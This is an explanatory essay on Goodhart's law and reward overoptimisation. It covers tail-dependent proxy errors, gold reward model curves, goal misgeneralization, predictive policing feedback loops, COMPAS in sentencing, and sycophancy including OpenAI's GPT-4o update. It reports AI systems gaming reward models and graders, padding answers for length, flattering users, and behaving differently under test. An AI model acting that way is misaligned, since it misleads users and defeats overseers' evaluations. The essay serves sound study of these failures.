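For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb. If ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal across all candidates, the share of candidates kept should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1). With a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping at least about the top half, and with 0.99, at least the top 14 percent. Safely keeping only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. Normally distributed errors allow much stricter selection. With an overall correlation of 0.99, the correlation among the top one in 50 billion candidates would still be about 0.7.

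The rule is rough because it was derived for a bounded goal and small errors. If the true value also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. When the true value has the heavier tail, extreme scores mostly reflect extreme value, and the measure works better under strong selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the error has the heavier tail, yet harm begins only when selecting around the top one in 4 million. Following the rule would have meant stopping at the top 0.4 percent.

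A proxy's correlation with the true goal across ordinary candidates does not show how hard designers can safely optimise it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate this with a simulated recommender, scored by a test that underestimates how strongly past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. The version with the best test score had a satisfaction score of 986, while the highest satisfaction score of any version was 56,539.

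### Heavy tails and KL divergence

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reaches similar conclusions for broader classes of distribution, also assuming that error and true value are independent. If the error's tail is heavier than any exponential and sufficiently heavier than the true value's, raising the threshold eventually returns the average true value to that of unselected outputs, which is the "catastrophe" of the title. If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit.

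Their other main result concerns systems trained with a limit on KL divergence. Suppose a starting model's chance of earning a reward above t is 1/t³. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. Training that made them occur once in 1,000 outputs would add about 1.5 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.013. Training that made rewards above a million occur once in a million outputs would add the same 1.5, with a KL divergence of 0.00003. If these rewards are errors, the average proxy reward has risen while nearly every output has stayed the same.

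With heavy-tailed rewards, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model, yet be no more useful. With light-tailed rewards, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in average reward. The theorem shows that such behaviour is possible, but not that training would produce it, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

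Even without heavy tails, weakening the penalty on KL divergence can greatly magnify the proxy's errors. With a penalty of weight β, a proxy that overrates an output by 0.5 multiplies that output's relative probability by an extra factor of e^(0.5/β). That factor is 1.6 when β is 1 and 148 when β is 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a general version of this relationship, in which the effect of proxy error on the true reward grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

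### Leaving the familiar range

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways extremal Goodhart can arise, neither of which depends on luck. They call one a change of regime and illustrate it with wind speed, which follows one relationship with height near the ground and another above the atmospheric boundary layer. A formula that is correct at low altitudes will therefore fail for anyone who uses it to find the windiest altitude.

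In their other case, the relationship is the same everywhere, but the designers have learned only a simplified version of it. Suppose that the true quality of an answer x hundred words long is x − 0.1x², and that a reward model is trained only on answers of up to 100 words. Within that range, quality is nearly proportional to length, so the model learns to give an answer a score of x. For a 100-word answer, the score is 1 and the true quality is 0.9. Quality peaks at 500 words, where it is 2.5 and the score is 5. At 1,000 words, the score is 10 and the quality is zero. The reward model was nearly right about every answer in its training data, but optimisation led the system to produce answers longer than any of those.

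Gao and colleagues report a realistic example, in which optimised models wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the same general explanation for current systems, and adds that superficial signs of quality dominate the score once outputs are unlike the evaluator's training data.

### Measuring the curve with a gold reward model

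Measuring overoptimisation requires measuring the true objective at every stage, and collecting enough human judgements for this is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. It scored pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled as preferred. The researchers generated 100,000 of these comparisons, set aside a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its gold score.

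They plotted the results against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Taking the square root makes the gain roughly proportional to d as long as the proxy is reliable. This is because, if scores are normally distributed, the best of n outputs scores about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average, while the KL divergence of best-of-n grows roughly as ln n.

The gold score, measured from that of the starting model, fitted these two curves:

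- best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the initial gains and β describes how quickly they erode. Both values depend on the method and the proxy. This β is unrelated to the weight of a KL penalty.

For best-of-n, the slope of the gold score is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/2β, with a gain of α²/4β. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. The gain falls back to zero at d = 4, a KL divergence of 16.

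For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gain is α − β ln d − β. The gain peaks at a distance of d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. It falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The formula cannot be right very close to the starting model, because it implies that the slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data for n up to 1,000. They then ran an experiment with n up to 60,000, and the curve predicted the results well. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance.

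Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of improvement or overoptimisation, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same optimisation pressure across methods. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers compared gold scores at the same proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it started from a better position, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also about the same for both models. This is some evidence against the idea that a more capable model automatically exploits a proxy faster, but the study compared only two sizes.

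Independent normal noise cannot explain the decline, because with such noise the expected true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the β term to extremal Goodhart. The gold score initially rises more slowly than the proxy score, which they attribute to regressional Goodhart. This interpretation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the two effects.

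### The gold model is also a proxy

The gold model is itself a stand-in for people, and its scores can differ greatly from their judgements. One sample question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n at 10, the selected answer was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n at 100, the proxy preferred an answer about a tornado, and the gold score fell to −0.34. With n at 30,000, the selected answer described a pothole that lets in water and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this answer at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

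Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want. Their curves measure how one model's scores diverge from another's, so an optimised system could get worse by human standards before its gold score began to fall.

The same rise and fall appears with a different judge and no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferred and rejected answers. The researchers trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with ones written by people. As the models were allowed more KL divergence, their win rate rose and then fell.

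Some runs with loose limits did best after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model began to get worse soonest, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three methods. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a simple parabola in d fitted them about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact formula.

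### Why light-tailed errors can still do harm

If heavy-tailed errors caused the decline, reward models should sometimes give enormous scores. Kwa and colleagues looked for such scores in two open models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, using random strings of text and answers from a chat model. The scores mostly followed a nearly normal distribution, though the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. A computer search for high-scoring text found no enormous scores either. Using its best result in 1 percent of outputs would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

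These tests suggest that the errors have light tails, but they cannot exclude rare exceptions, and Gao and colleagues' models may have been different. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the theory predicts no decline in quality. Kwa and colleagues therefore conclude that the errors probably depend on quality, so the outputs a reward model overrates most also tend to be bad.

They give an example that shows how fragile the favourable result is. True value is normally distributed with a variance of 1. The reward model scores outputs worth between −1 and 1 with normal errors of variance 4, and scores all others without error. The average error is zero at every true value, and no error has a heavy tail. Yet the average true value is about 0.74 for outputs scoring above 1 and only about 0.32 for those scoring above 4. Nearly all the outputs scoring above 4 are mediocre ones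 that received large positive errors. An output worth more than 1 is scored without error, so it can score above 4 only if its true value is above 4.

If every output received errors with a variance of 4, the average true value of those scoring above 4 would be 0.98. Making the reward model perfect on the best and worst outputs has therefore made strong selection less useful. As the threshold rises, the average true value approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because outputs near the top of the mediocre range need slightly smaller errors to pass it. It stays below the high values that independent errors would allow.

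Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence between true value and error more systematically. If the two are jointly normal and the true value varies more than the error, selection keeps raising the true value however they are correlated. They also construct a case in which large, heavy-tailed errors occur mostly in poor candidates. Selection then drives the true value to zero, its minimum, and the fall is faster when the error's tail is lighter. A light tail therefore does not guarantee safety when errors depend on quality.

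In the worst case, the expected true value falls towards minus infinity as selection on the proxy becomes stricter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example of this in which the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but has a heavier tail for worse candidates. A designer who checked only the average and variance of the errors would not detect the problem.

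### A geometric account

The true reward can rise and then fall even when the proxy contains no randomness. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains this curve geometrically for small decision problems, such as finding a route across a grid. Like Skalse and colleagues' proof, it describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and the proxy and the true reward each correspond to the direction in which that reward increases fastest.

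Training roughly follows the direction in which the proxy rises fastest. If this is less than 90 degrees from the direction in which the true reward rises fastest, both rewards increase at first. When training reaches a face of the solid, it turns and moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may be a direction that lowers the true reward.

A two-dimensional example shows how the true reward can start to fall while the proxy keeps rising. Two quantities, x and y, cannot be negative and sum to at most 8. The true reward is 3x + 4y and the proxy is x.

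| Stage | x (the proxy) | y | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Training reaches the limit | 5 | 3 | 27 |
| Training has followed the limit to its end | 8 | 0 | 24 |

Before training reaches the limit, it can raise x without changing y. Along the limit, each unit of x gained takes away a unit of y, which is worth more, so the true reward falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has the same trade-off, but here both rewards are linear, so the decline does not require diminishing returns. Each time training reaches a new face of the feasible region, it changes direction, and the true reward may start to fall. This risk is smaller when the two rewards point in similar directions, and it grows as optimisation continues.

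To measure how common the effect is, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small problems, including grids, trees and random networks, with up to 512 states. For each problem, they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and blended it with the other in different proportions to make ten proxies. They trained policies at increasing levels of optimisation pressure and recorded a Goodhart effect whenever the true reward ended below its earlier peak. This happened in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases.

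That figure is for randomly generated rewards and includes even small declines. Designers choose proxies deliberately, so their proxies should be better than random ones, but real tasks also offer many more ways to exploit a proxy. The study shows that the effect arises easily, without any unusual errors, but is far from universal.

### Curves with other shapes

When a method selects among a model's outputs without retraining it, optimising the proxy harder can make the true reward rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise, depending on the conditions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025) for this finding.

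True value can decline immediately even without an unusual distribution. Suppose true value has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, so that good outputs tend to receive low errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula implies that each extra point of score lowers the expected true value by 0.25. Because the harm starts at the first step, a designer could discover it by checking a modest sample of ordinary outputs, whereas a proxy that works well at first is harder to detect.

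A decline may also reverse. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated the effect of log-normal errors, whose logarithm is normally distributed, the average true value rose, fell and then rose above its earlier peak as optimisation increased. They warn that the calculation may be unreliable and that the pattern may not hold for smaller errors. Still, a falling true reward shows that optimisation is doing harm at that point, but not what much more optimisation would do.

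### How much optimisation the data can support

The reliability of a reward model depends on how many comparisons it has learned from. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but no neat formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a study from MIT published in September, propose that the achievable gain grows in proportion to

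√min(K, ln M),

where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons.

The formula comes from a simple model in which every possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of responses are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and give no information about any other responses. Even a system that knew the rewards of those 2pM responses exactly could only choose the best of them, which limits the average gain to σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). A KL divergence of K also limits the gain to σ√(2K), so the maximum gain is the lower of the two limits. Aouad and colleagues prove that well-chosen comparisons can get within a constant factor of this maximum.

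Extra data therefore brings diminishing returns. If all responses were relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the data ceiling by only 38 percent. If K is already the lower limit, more comparisons would not raise the ceiling at all.

To test the formula, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them for comparison, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. Using 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they then found the highest average gold score each proxy achieved at any level of optimisation.

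For the smallest proxy with best-of-n selection, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 percent for a curve based on √M and 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. The √(ln M) curve explained 98.9 percent for the middle proxy and 97.2 percent for the largest. Adding realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, lowered these fits to around 95 or 96 percent.

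The evidence that the curve depends on ln M is much stronger than the evidence that it depends on the square root of ln M. A curve based on plain ln M explained 99.0 percent of the variation for the smallest proxy, and fitted slightly better than the square-root curve when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, the square-root curve fitted significantly better.

Aouad and colleagues advise setting K close to ln(pM). A lower limit would waste information in the comparisons, while a higher one would allow optimisation for differences that the data cannot establish. In best-of-n selection, K is roughly ln n − 1 when n is large, so n should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons and a p of 0.01, the formula gives a KL divergence of about 8, or the best of roughly 8,000 answers. But p is a simplification that nobody has measured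 for real prompts, so the formula is more reliable for how the limit should grow with the number of comparisons than for its exact value.

The theory also gives an upper limit on gains but doesn't predict the full performance curve. It assumes a proxy that makes the best possible use of the comparisons, so optimising it past the point of maximum gain would do no harm on average. A real reward model's performance can fall after its peak, by an amount that depends on errors the theory leaves out.

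As in Gao and colleagues' study, a gold model replaced people, and the experiments selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training the language model. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the number of prompts rose with the number of comparisons, from 2 to 1,000. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from more varied prompts, and 300,000 comparisons drawn from a narrow range of prompts might support much less optimisation.

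## What changes between training and deployment

The experiments with gold reward models tested each system on prompts much like those its proxy had learned from. Conditions are seldom so constant in deployment. New cases may differ from those in training, the system's decisions may alter the data it later receives, people may react to it, and officials may use it for decisions its designers didn't plan for. Any of these can make the proxy diverge from the true objective after the system has passed all its tests.

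### Cases unlike those in training

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases in a system's training data and the cases it meets in use. It does harm when a feature that accompanied the goal in training no longer does. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the original coin experiment using CoinRun, a platform game in which reaching the coin earned 10 points and nothing else earned any. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so running right earned the same reward as seeking the coin. When the coin was placed at random, the agent ignored it and still dodged enemies and obstacles on its way to the end of the level.

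An agent can also run into a coin by accident, which makes the failure easy to mistake for partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59 percent of levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.5 percent. The difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The misleading feature need not match the goal perfectly in training. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was sensible. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward. In a maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, which left open whether colour or shape mattered. When they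 then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level, and their agent learned to find it anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explains why a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose an agent can score between 0 and 1 in each level, and loses reward for going to the wrong place in only 1 percent of training levels. An agent that fails all of those levels loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may never correct it. If nearly every level in deployment separates the two goals, the same agent fails in nearly all of them.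 In two of the games the paper tested, standard training kept producing the wrong goal until about 10 percent of levels separated it from the right one. In a third game, the threshold was about 1 percent.

Researchers can partly predict which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them again with another object. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, although the agents had never had to choose between two objects in training. A model that gave each object a single score per agent correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the pairs not used to fit the model, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences.

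Shape usually mattered more than colour. The yellow gem experiment found the opposite, which is a reason not to generalise from either. Preferences learned in the first stage of training often persisted through the second, and swapping the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. So two agents that do equally well on their latest task may behave differently in new cases because of what they learned before it. These were small agents in simple mazes, but large AI systems also go through several stages of training.

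### Decisions that change the data

A system can also cause the shift itself. Predictive policing software uses crime records to forecast where crime will occur, and police send patrols there. The patrols find crimes, which enter the records and shape the next forecast. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) use an urn model to represent this loop in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*.

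In a simple model of police patrols, an urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Each day, the police department draws a ball at random, sends its only officer to the matching district, and returns the ball. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. Finding a crime in A makes a visit to A more likely the next day, while a crime in B on the same day goes unrecorded.

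Suppose an officer finds a crime on one in ten visits to either district, and the records start with 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. Over 1,000 days, about 600 visits to A add 60 records and about 400 visits to B add 40. The gap in recorded crimes grows from 20 to 40, although the districts have equal crime, and the new data seem to confirm the old ratio.

Chance also matters, because a district where patrols happen to find more crime early on then gets more patrols. Ensign and colleagues show that when districts have equal crime, a district's long-run share of patrols follows a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting records.

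| Starting records, A and B | Average long-run share of patrols in A | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 29 points |
| 6 and 4 | 60% | 15 points |
| 60 and 40 | 60% | 5 points |

With few records, luck decides which district gets most of the patrols. With many, the original imbalance persists.

If two districts' crime rates differ at all, even by as little as 10 versus 11 percent, the model eventually sends every patrol to the district with the higher rate. This could take a very long time. If the districts started with equal records and chance played no part, the 11 percent district would receive 60 percent of patrols only after the other district's records had grown 58-fold, and 90 percent only after they had grown about 3.5 billion-fold. Discarding old records speeds this up because recent patrols then account for more of the data.

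The best-known evidence based on real police records comes from Oakland, California. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac combined a model of the city's population with a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived. Drug use appeared fairly even across the city, but two largely non-White, low-income areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than areas elsewhere. They then ran the police records through a published algorithm from PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups. In a second simulation, they added 20 percent to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and its forecasts concentrated increasingly on those places.

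The study simulated patrols and used no actual PredPol predictions, as The Markup (2021) notes. PredPol replied that it does not forecast drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. Its founders later reported that in Los Angeles, the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether software or human analysts chose the locations. That suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, but both could have been following the same biased records. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum argues that the feedback loop does not depend on the drug estimates, because even representative records become unrepresentative if patrols go where crime is forecast and find extra crime there.

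PredPol's reply is relevant to the strength of the feedback loop, because residents report many crimes when no patrol is present. Ensign and colleagues applied their urn model to the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug incidents. Estimated drug use justified sending 57 percent of patrols to the busier district. The model sent all patrols there when it used only crimes that officers discovered. If residents' reports have equal weight and reflect true crime rates, the formula gives a long-run share of about 60 percent, which is still too high but much closer to 57 percent.

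Correcting for patrol rates can remove the feedback loop in predictive policing. Ensign and colleagues discard each crime that officers discover with a probability equal to its district's share of patrols. If district A gets 90 percent of patrols and district B gets 10 percent, equal crime produces nine times as many discoveries in A. The system keeps one in ten of A's discoveries and nine in ten of B's, so both districts add equally to the records. In simulations, this brought the urn model's patrol shares close to the correct ones. PredPol's forecasts also fluctuated around the correct shares, but they remained noisy.

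The correction works only if a visit is equally likely to uncover a crime in either district. If officers search harder in A and find twice as many crimes per visit there, the corrected system will give A two thirds of the patrols even when both districts have equal crime. The correction also requires police to keep visiting both districts, since it cannot account for crimes in a place officers never visit. Reports from residents do not need this correction, because they do not depend on where the patrols went.

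### People and surroundings that respond

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four variants of Goodhart's law, two of which, the causal and the adversarial, concern changes that someone's actions bring about. In the causal variant, the designers themselves cause the change. For example, a planner uses a model of wind speeds to choose a site for windmills. The model may be correct, but enough windmills in one place will slow the wind. In another example, a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two different tests may both rise, but the scores on one then predict the scores on the other less well.

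The usual example of adversarial Goodhart is a story, possibly untrue, about colonial India, where the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The same act can be causal or adversarial Goodhart, depending on who does it. A head teacher who changes pupils' marks makes the head's own measure useless, which is causal Goodhart, while a teacher who changes them to earn a bonus is exploiting someone else's measure, which is adversarial Goodhart.

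El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulated recommender is a causal case, because its user is not trying to mislead anyone. Each item is a number, and the user likes an item more the closer it is to their current taste. Their taste starts at 0.2 and then becomes a weighted average of that starting value and all the items they have seen. After each item, the user says whether they would have preferred a higher or lower number. The recommender moves in that direction by ω/t, where t is the round number and ω is a setting that differs between versions of the recommender.

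In the designers' test, the user's original taste has the weight of 50 items, so recommendations take 50 rounds to make up half of the user's taste. They take only five rounds for the real user in the simulation, whose original taste has the weight of five items. As a result, a version with an ω of 0.19 came first on the test, with a score of 61,099 over 100 rounds, although a version with an ω of 0.31 was far better for the real user.

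The gap is this large largely because of the scoring rule. A single exact match earns 100,000 points, more than the winning version earned in the whole test, so a small change in taste can turn a very high score into an ordinary one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang accept that the example is not compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice. Their true objective also measures satisfaction using tastes that the recommender has already changed, so it omits whether the change was good for the user.

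The adversarial variant arises in a recommender when people learn what it rewards. El-Mhamdi and Hoang mention medical misinformation, such as false cures, which can spread because platforms often optimise for engagement.

### A tool in a new job

A measure can also stop matching the goal because someone changes the goal. *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung, 2020) describes how risk tools in American criminal justice spread from probation to pretrial decisions and most recently to sentencing. Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment, and Wisconsin's department adopted it statewide in 2012. A high score that can be a reason to offer someone more help in corrections can become a reason to send them to prison when a court uses it at sentencing.

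Eric Loomis's case shows how the use of a risk score can change between training and deployment. Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included high COMPAS scores for pretrial, general and violent reoffending, along with a warning that the scores were not intended to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.

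The prosecution nevertheless presented the scores as factors in sentencing. The judge ruled out probation, citing the risk assessment along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision. The two sentences totaled six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis appealed, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the refusal to resentence him. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Bradley (2016) wrote for the court that a risk tool was "a poor fit" for deciding the length and severity of a sentence, because sentencing has purposes, such as deterrence and retribution, that COMPAS does not address. Another problem was that COMPAS compared defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study of its accuracy in Wisconsin.

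Under the ruling, judges may consult the score when assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison that person. This distinction is hard to apply because a judge who concludes that supervision would be unsafe has few alternatives to prison.

The case is better evidence that COMPAS was put to a new use than that the new use caused harm. The trial judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without the scores, and Bradley concluded that they had received little or no weight. This fits the wider evidence that judges often depart from risk scores. In the headline of its notice of the ruling, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, Equivant said that the court affirmed the use of COMPAS in sentencing. But the court also required written warnings, including one that the company did not develop COMPAS for that purpose.

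### What tests on fixed data can reveal

Designers usually test a system on a fixed set of past cases. Such a test can expose the coin agent's fault if it includes levels with the coin in other places and a baseline for how often an agent collects the coin by accident. It cannot distinguish between two goals that lead to the same behavior in every test case, and adding more cases of the same kind does not help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a similar general result, that training may produce an agent with the wrong goal if the training cases fit two substantially different goals. Even well-chosen cases may miss the fault in a language model that behaves differently when tested.

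Testing a predictive policing system on past records can be misleading. The test records come from the same patrols as the training records, so a forecast that sends officers back to the same streets may score well. Comparing the records with an independent source, such as the health survey in the Oakland study, can show that they are unrepresentative. But observing the feedback loop between forecasts and patrols requires using the forecasts to direct patrols, in a simulation or in the field. Osoba and colleagues argue for examining the whole chain of decisions, because a tool that seems fair in isolation can still produce a runaway loop.

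El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the same limitation for systems that influence their users. A fixed test uses the same data whichever algorithm designers choose, but an algorithm's real performance depends on data it helps to create. Designers can simulate the users' response, but then the test is only as good as their estimate of that response, which was the recommender's weak point. A small live trial could observe the response directly, but it might miss slow changes in taste, or people who start to exploit the measure only once a lot depends on it.

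When a tool is put to a new use, past records can show whether it still predicts its original outcome. Bradley's opinion cites mixed results for COMPAS. The New York probation study found its accuracy satisfactory, while a 2007 report for California's corrections department found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A later California study found that the general score met the usual standard of accuracy but the violence score did not. A similar study in Wisconsin could have shown Loomis's judge how well the scores predicted new offences there. It could not have shown how much a predicted offence should add to a sentence, because court records contain only the sentences judges gave, which may differ from what offenders deserved.

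## Language models trained on approval and tests

Developers first train a language model (a program that generates text) to predict the next word in a large collection of writing, and then use reinforcement learning to make good answers more likely. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer, but there is no record of correct answers for much of what people ask.

### What the scores miss

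The score usually comes from people's preferences, another AI model or an automatic check. When it comes from people, a reward model condenses their judgements into a single number. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that one number cannot express how people's values differ and depend on context. Features that often accompanied approval, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting, can then earn reward by themselves. Length can also earn reward, because raters find complex answers hard to evaluate and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. In research that the survey cites, answers grew longer during training through repetition and empty phrases, and length accounted for much of the apparent improvement.

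AI graders can score far more answers than people can. But the system in training then learns from one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots and stylistic biases. It can learn to suit the grader, for example by using formatting that raises its score whatever the quality of the answer. Graders that mark reasoning step by step also give longer steps higher marks, even when the logic is the same.

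In mathematics, developers can automatically compare a model's final answer with a known one. In programming, they can use unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected results. Tone and flattery affect neither check. But checking only the final answer gives a lucky guess with an invented derivation the same reward as a valid proof, and unit tests miss errors in anything they do not run, such as the program's handling of unusual inputs.

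### From raters' preferences to sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them when an honest answer would not. It can begin with raters who prefer answers that confirm their own views. Suppose that, 60 percent of the time, raters choose a wrong answer that agrees with them over a correct one that contradicts them. A reward model fits these choices by scoring the agreeable answer about 0.41 higher. The choices don't show why the raters made them, so the reward model may also give higher scores to agreeable answers on other topics.

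Training the assistant against this reward model then magnifies the preference if the KL penalty's weight, β, is below 1. If the two answers start out equally likely, a β of 1 leads the assistant to give the agreeable answer 60 percent of the time, the same share as among the raters. That share rises to 84 percent with a β of 0.25 and 98 percent with a β of 0.1, at which point the assistant almost never gives the correct answer, although the raters chose it 40 percent of the time.

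Sycophancy may get worse as models become more capable. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a test called Beacon, in which 12 models had to choose between a truthful answer and a submissive one. Larger models were more sycophantic, which the survey attributes to their skill at inferring what a user believes. The survey also distinguishes stock phrases of agreement, which a simple penalty can reduce, from answers that argue for the user's view and omit the evidence against it.

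Sycophancy also varies by subject. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations seeking personal guidance, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. The classifier assessed, among other things, whether Claude was willing to push back and whether its praise was in proportion to the merit of an idea. Its ratings are themselves a proxy for sycophancy, and probably a less reliable one on spiritual questions, where people disagree about what an honest answer would be.

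### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and the other changes had each looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

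Suppose flattery loses 1 point on the main signal and gains 2 on user ratings. It lowers the total reward if ratings have less than a third of the weight, and raises it if they have more. Several small adjustments could each look harmless because they keep the weight on ratings below a third, but together push it above.

OpenAI's tests before release did not reveal the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

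The trial was unlikely to expose the model's sycophancy, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, which was whether users were pleased. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had not measured it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about a reply just after reading it, and people may feel differently about flattering advice once they have acted on it.

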